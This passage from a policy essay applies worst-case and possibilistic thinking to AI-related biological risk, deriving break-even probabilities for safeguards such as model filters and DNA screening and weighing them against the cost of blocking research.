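The sociologist Lee Clarke thinks people should do more worst-case thinking, which means considering consequences first, for example by asking what would happen if terrorists seized four airliners. In *Worst Cases* (2005), Clarke objects to the usual view that it is irrational to worry about improbable disasters such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. In *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), Clarke adds that large disasters are too few to form a meaningful distribution for calculating probabilities.

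Clarke offers possibilistic thinking as a complement to probability. It highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood of occurrence", so a document that describes a catastrophe but gives no indication of its likelihood falls short of Clarke's standard as well as Sunstein's.

Writers who don't give probabilities can still say more than that something "could" happen. *What's the worst case?* proposes distinguishing several types of possibility to convey what people know about the future. For instance, researchers have used AI to generate a working virus that infects bacteria, but nobody has shown or ruled out that a chatbot can take a novice all the way to an epidemic. "AI could do this" describes both cases, although the evidence for them is very different.

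The paper acknowledges that its scheme casts doubt on the standard rules for rational decisions, because those rules need probabilities. Under maximin, the best-known rule that doesn't need them, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein allows that people who can't assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case" in this way.

Maximin has strange implications for safeguards, however. Suppose an epidemic would cost $11.8 trillion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance of one. Without the safeguard, the worst outcome is a loss of $11.8 trillion. With it, the worst outcome is a loss of $11.801 trillion, because an epidemic could still happen and the government would also have paid for the safeguard. A government following maximin would therefore reject the safeguard, along with any other spending that left the same epidemic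 possible. But it would pay up to $11.8 trillion for a measure that made an epidemic impossible.

When experts can't agree on the probabilities, a situation called deep uncertainty, analysts often look for options that do reasonably well across a wide range of assumptions. This approach suits a field in which the middle half of forecasts spans a factor of 200. But someone still has to decide which range is plausible, and knowing only that an outcome is possible isn't enough to set that range.

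### When precautions conflict

The best argument for acting on a possibility alone is that waiting for a good estimate leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and an epidemic can't be undone. Anthropic argues that rare catastrophes like this give few early warnings, that society can't learn to prevent them by trial and error, and that defences against biological weapons are harder to build than defences against hacking. Good estimates also arrive late. Active Site's participants did their laboratory work over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, but the results came out only in 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Little is lost by starting a precaution now if it imposes little burden and is easy to reverse.

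This is close to the precautionary principle that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

Anthropic took a precaution of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. To explain the decision, it quotes a US intelligence assessment that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats", and notes that several states probably have offensive weapons programmes. The block let it offer the model to people in other fields. A company can also relax a filter later, but it can't recall published model weights.

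But the same argument supports the opposite policy. A block on biology could delay a vaccine, and a million people could die as a result. If a possible catastrophe is enough to decide the policy, this one would rule out the filter. The attack may be the more credible danger, but saying so means comparing probabilities. Applying the word "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration also requires a judgment about probability, because a measure's effect depends on how likely the harm was without it.

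Sunstein suggests that people pay more attention to probability when the downsides of ignoring it are "on screen". For example, in a study of airport security, frequent travellers, who would face more of the delays, were less willing to accept them to reduce a small risk. A simple calculation can also make the downsides of a biological safeguard visible.

### The break-even probability

Let *q* be the yearly probability of an epidemic that AI adds, *L* the loss if one happens, *r* the share of the added risk that a safeguard removes, and *C* the safeguard's yearly cost. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of *q* × *r* × *L* a year. It is worth having if that exceeds *C*, which means

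*q* > *C* ÷ (*L* × *r*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the added risk, with the loss of about $11.8 trillion per epidemic that Righetti's figures imply, it is

$1 billion ÷ ($11.8 trillion × 0.5) ≈ 0.017%,

or about one chance in 5,900 each year. Nobody needs to know *q* exactly to use this result. They only need to know which side of 0.017% it is on.

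The loss figure is somewhat uncertain. Anthropic quotes estimates of the world output lost to COVID-19 that range from $8.5 trillion over two years to $28 trillion over 2020 to 2025. The break-even probability would be 0.024% using the low estimate and 0.007% using the high one. These estimates measure lost output, while Righetti's figure is based on the value of lives, so an estimate that included both would lower the break-even probability further. A government's aversion to catastrophic losses would also lower it. If the government counted each dollar lost in an epidemic as two, the break-even probability would halve.

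In Righetti's AI scenario, AI adds 0.85 percentage points a year, which is 50 times the break-even level, so the $1 billion safeguard would prevent about $50 billion in losses a year. With the much lower rate of attempted attacks in Righetti's appendix, AI adds about 0.15 points, still nine times the break-even level. However, the models of mid-2025 probably did not meet the scenario's conditions.

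Some forecasters should reject the safeguard. A quarter of the 77 people surveyed about the laboratory trial put the whole risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less. Even if AI accounted for all of it, that is under a third of the break-even level. Someone who agrees with the median forecast of 0.3% should accept the safeguard if AI accounts for more than about 6% of the risk. (Their event isn't quite the same as Righetti's, so these comparisons are rough.)

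### What a bare "could" can justify

The next table keeps the same loss and the same halving of the risk, and changes only the cost.

| Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Roughly one year in |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.00017% | 590,000 |
| $100 million | 0.0017% | 59,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.017% | 5,900 |
| $10 billion | 0.17% | 590 |
| $100 billion | 1.7% | 59 |

A possibility claim establishes only that *q* is above zero. Every measure in the table requires some minimum value of *q*, so "could" doesn't justify even the $10 million measure without a lower bound. The bound can be very low for cheap measures. A writer who says that AI adds at least one chance in 100,000 a year has justified spending $10 million without giving a best estimate.

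The bound can also come from partial confidence. Suppose an official thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI adds at least 0.2 percentage points a year, and has no idea about the remaining 90%. Even if AI adds nothing in those cases, the average is at least 0.02 percentage points, which is enough to justify the $1 billion safeguard. "A real possibility" could support that much spending if the writer meant something like this, but the writer would have to give the official both numbers.

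If the measure costs $10 billion a year, the break-even probability is 0.17%, which lies between the added risk of 0.85 percentage points in Righetti's main scenario and 0.15 points with the lower rate of attempts. Whether the measure is worthwhile therefore depends on the rate of attempts, which is disputed. If both rates are equally likely, the government should go ahead, because it would gain about $40 billion a year at the higher rate and lose only about $1 billion at the lower one. Learning which rate is right would still be worth roughly $600 million a year, since the government could then avoid the loss. At $100 billion a year, the measure would break even only at an added risk of 1.7% a year, which is higher than any of the central estimates of biological risk in the first table.

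Weak evidence for an expensive rule can also be a legal problem. Sunstein cites a 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court required the workplace-safety regulator to show a "significant" risk before regulating, and a 1991 case in which an appeals court struck down an environmental rule because its costs were disproportionate. An American agency that justified a $10 billion rule by saying only that a harm "could" happen might lose in court, depending on the statute.

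The share of risk a safeguard removes matters as much as the probability. If attackers can get similar help from another company's model, one developer's safeguard might remove only 1% of the added risk. If it cost $1 billion, its break-even probability would be about 0.85%, so it would barely pay for itself even in Righetti's scenario. DNA screening, by contrast, also stops attackers who don't use AI. With Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, screening that cost $1 billion would pay for itself if it prevented about 6% of the baseline risk, even if AI added nothing. That supports the signatories' claim that the case for screening doesn't depend on a particular view of AI.

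The cost of a filter on biology must include the research it prevents. If a filter delayed medical advances enough to cause 1,000 deaths a year, those deaths alone would cost $8.75 billion a year at the value Righetti places on a life. The filter would then break even if the added risk of an attack were about 0.15% a year. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but this kind of calculation is a way to compare a possible attack with a possible delay.

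Anthropic came close to this kind of calculation in August. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. It expects novel weapons to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. Multiplying $13.8 trillion, one of the estimates it cites for lost output, by ten gives a loss of $138 trillion. A $1 billion safeguard that halved AI's contribution to the threat would then break even if that contribution were about 0.0014% a year. Anthropic's range for the whole threat is 0.0005% to 0.2% a year. The safeguard would be worth its cost at the top of that range even if AI accounted for only 1% of the threat, but not at the bottom, even if AI accounted for all of it.
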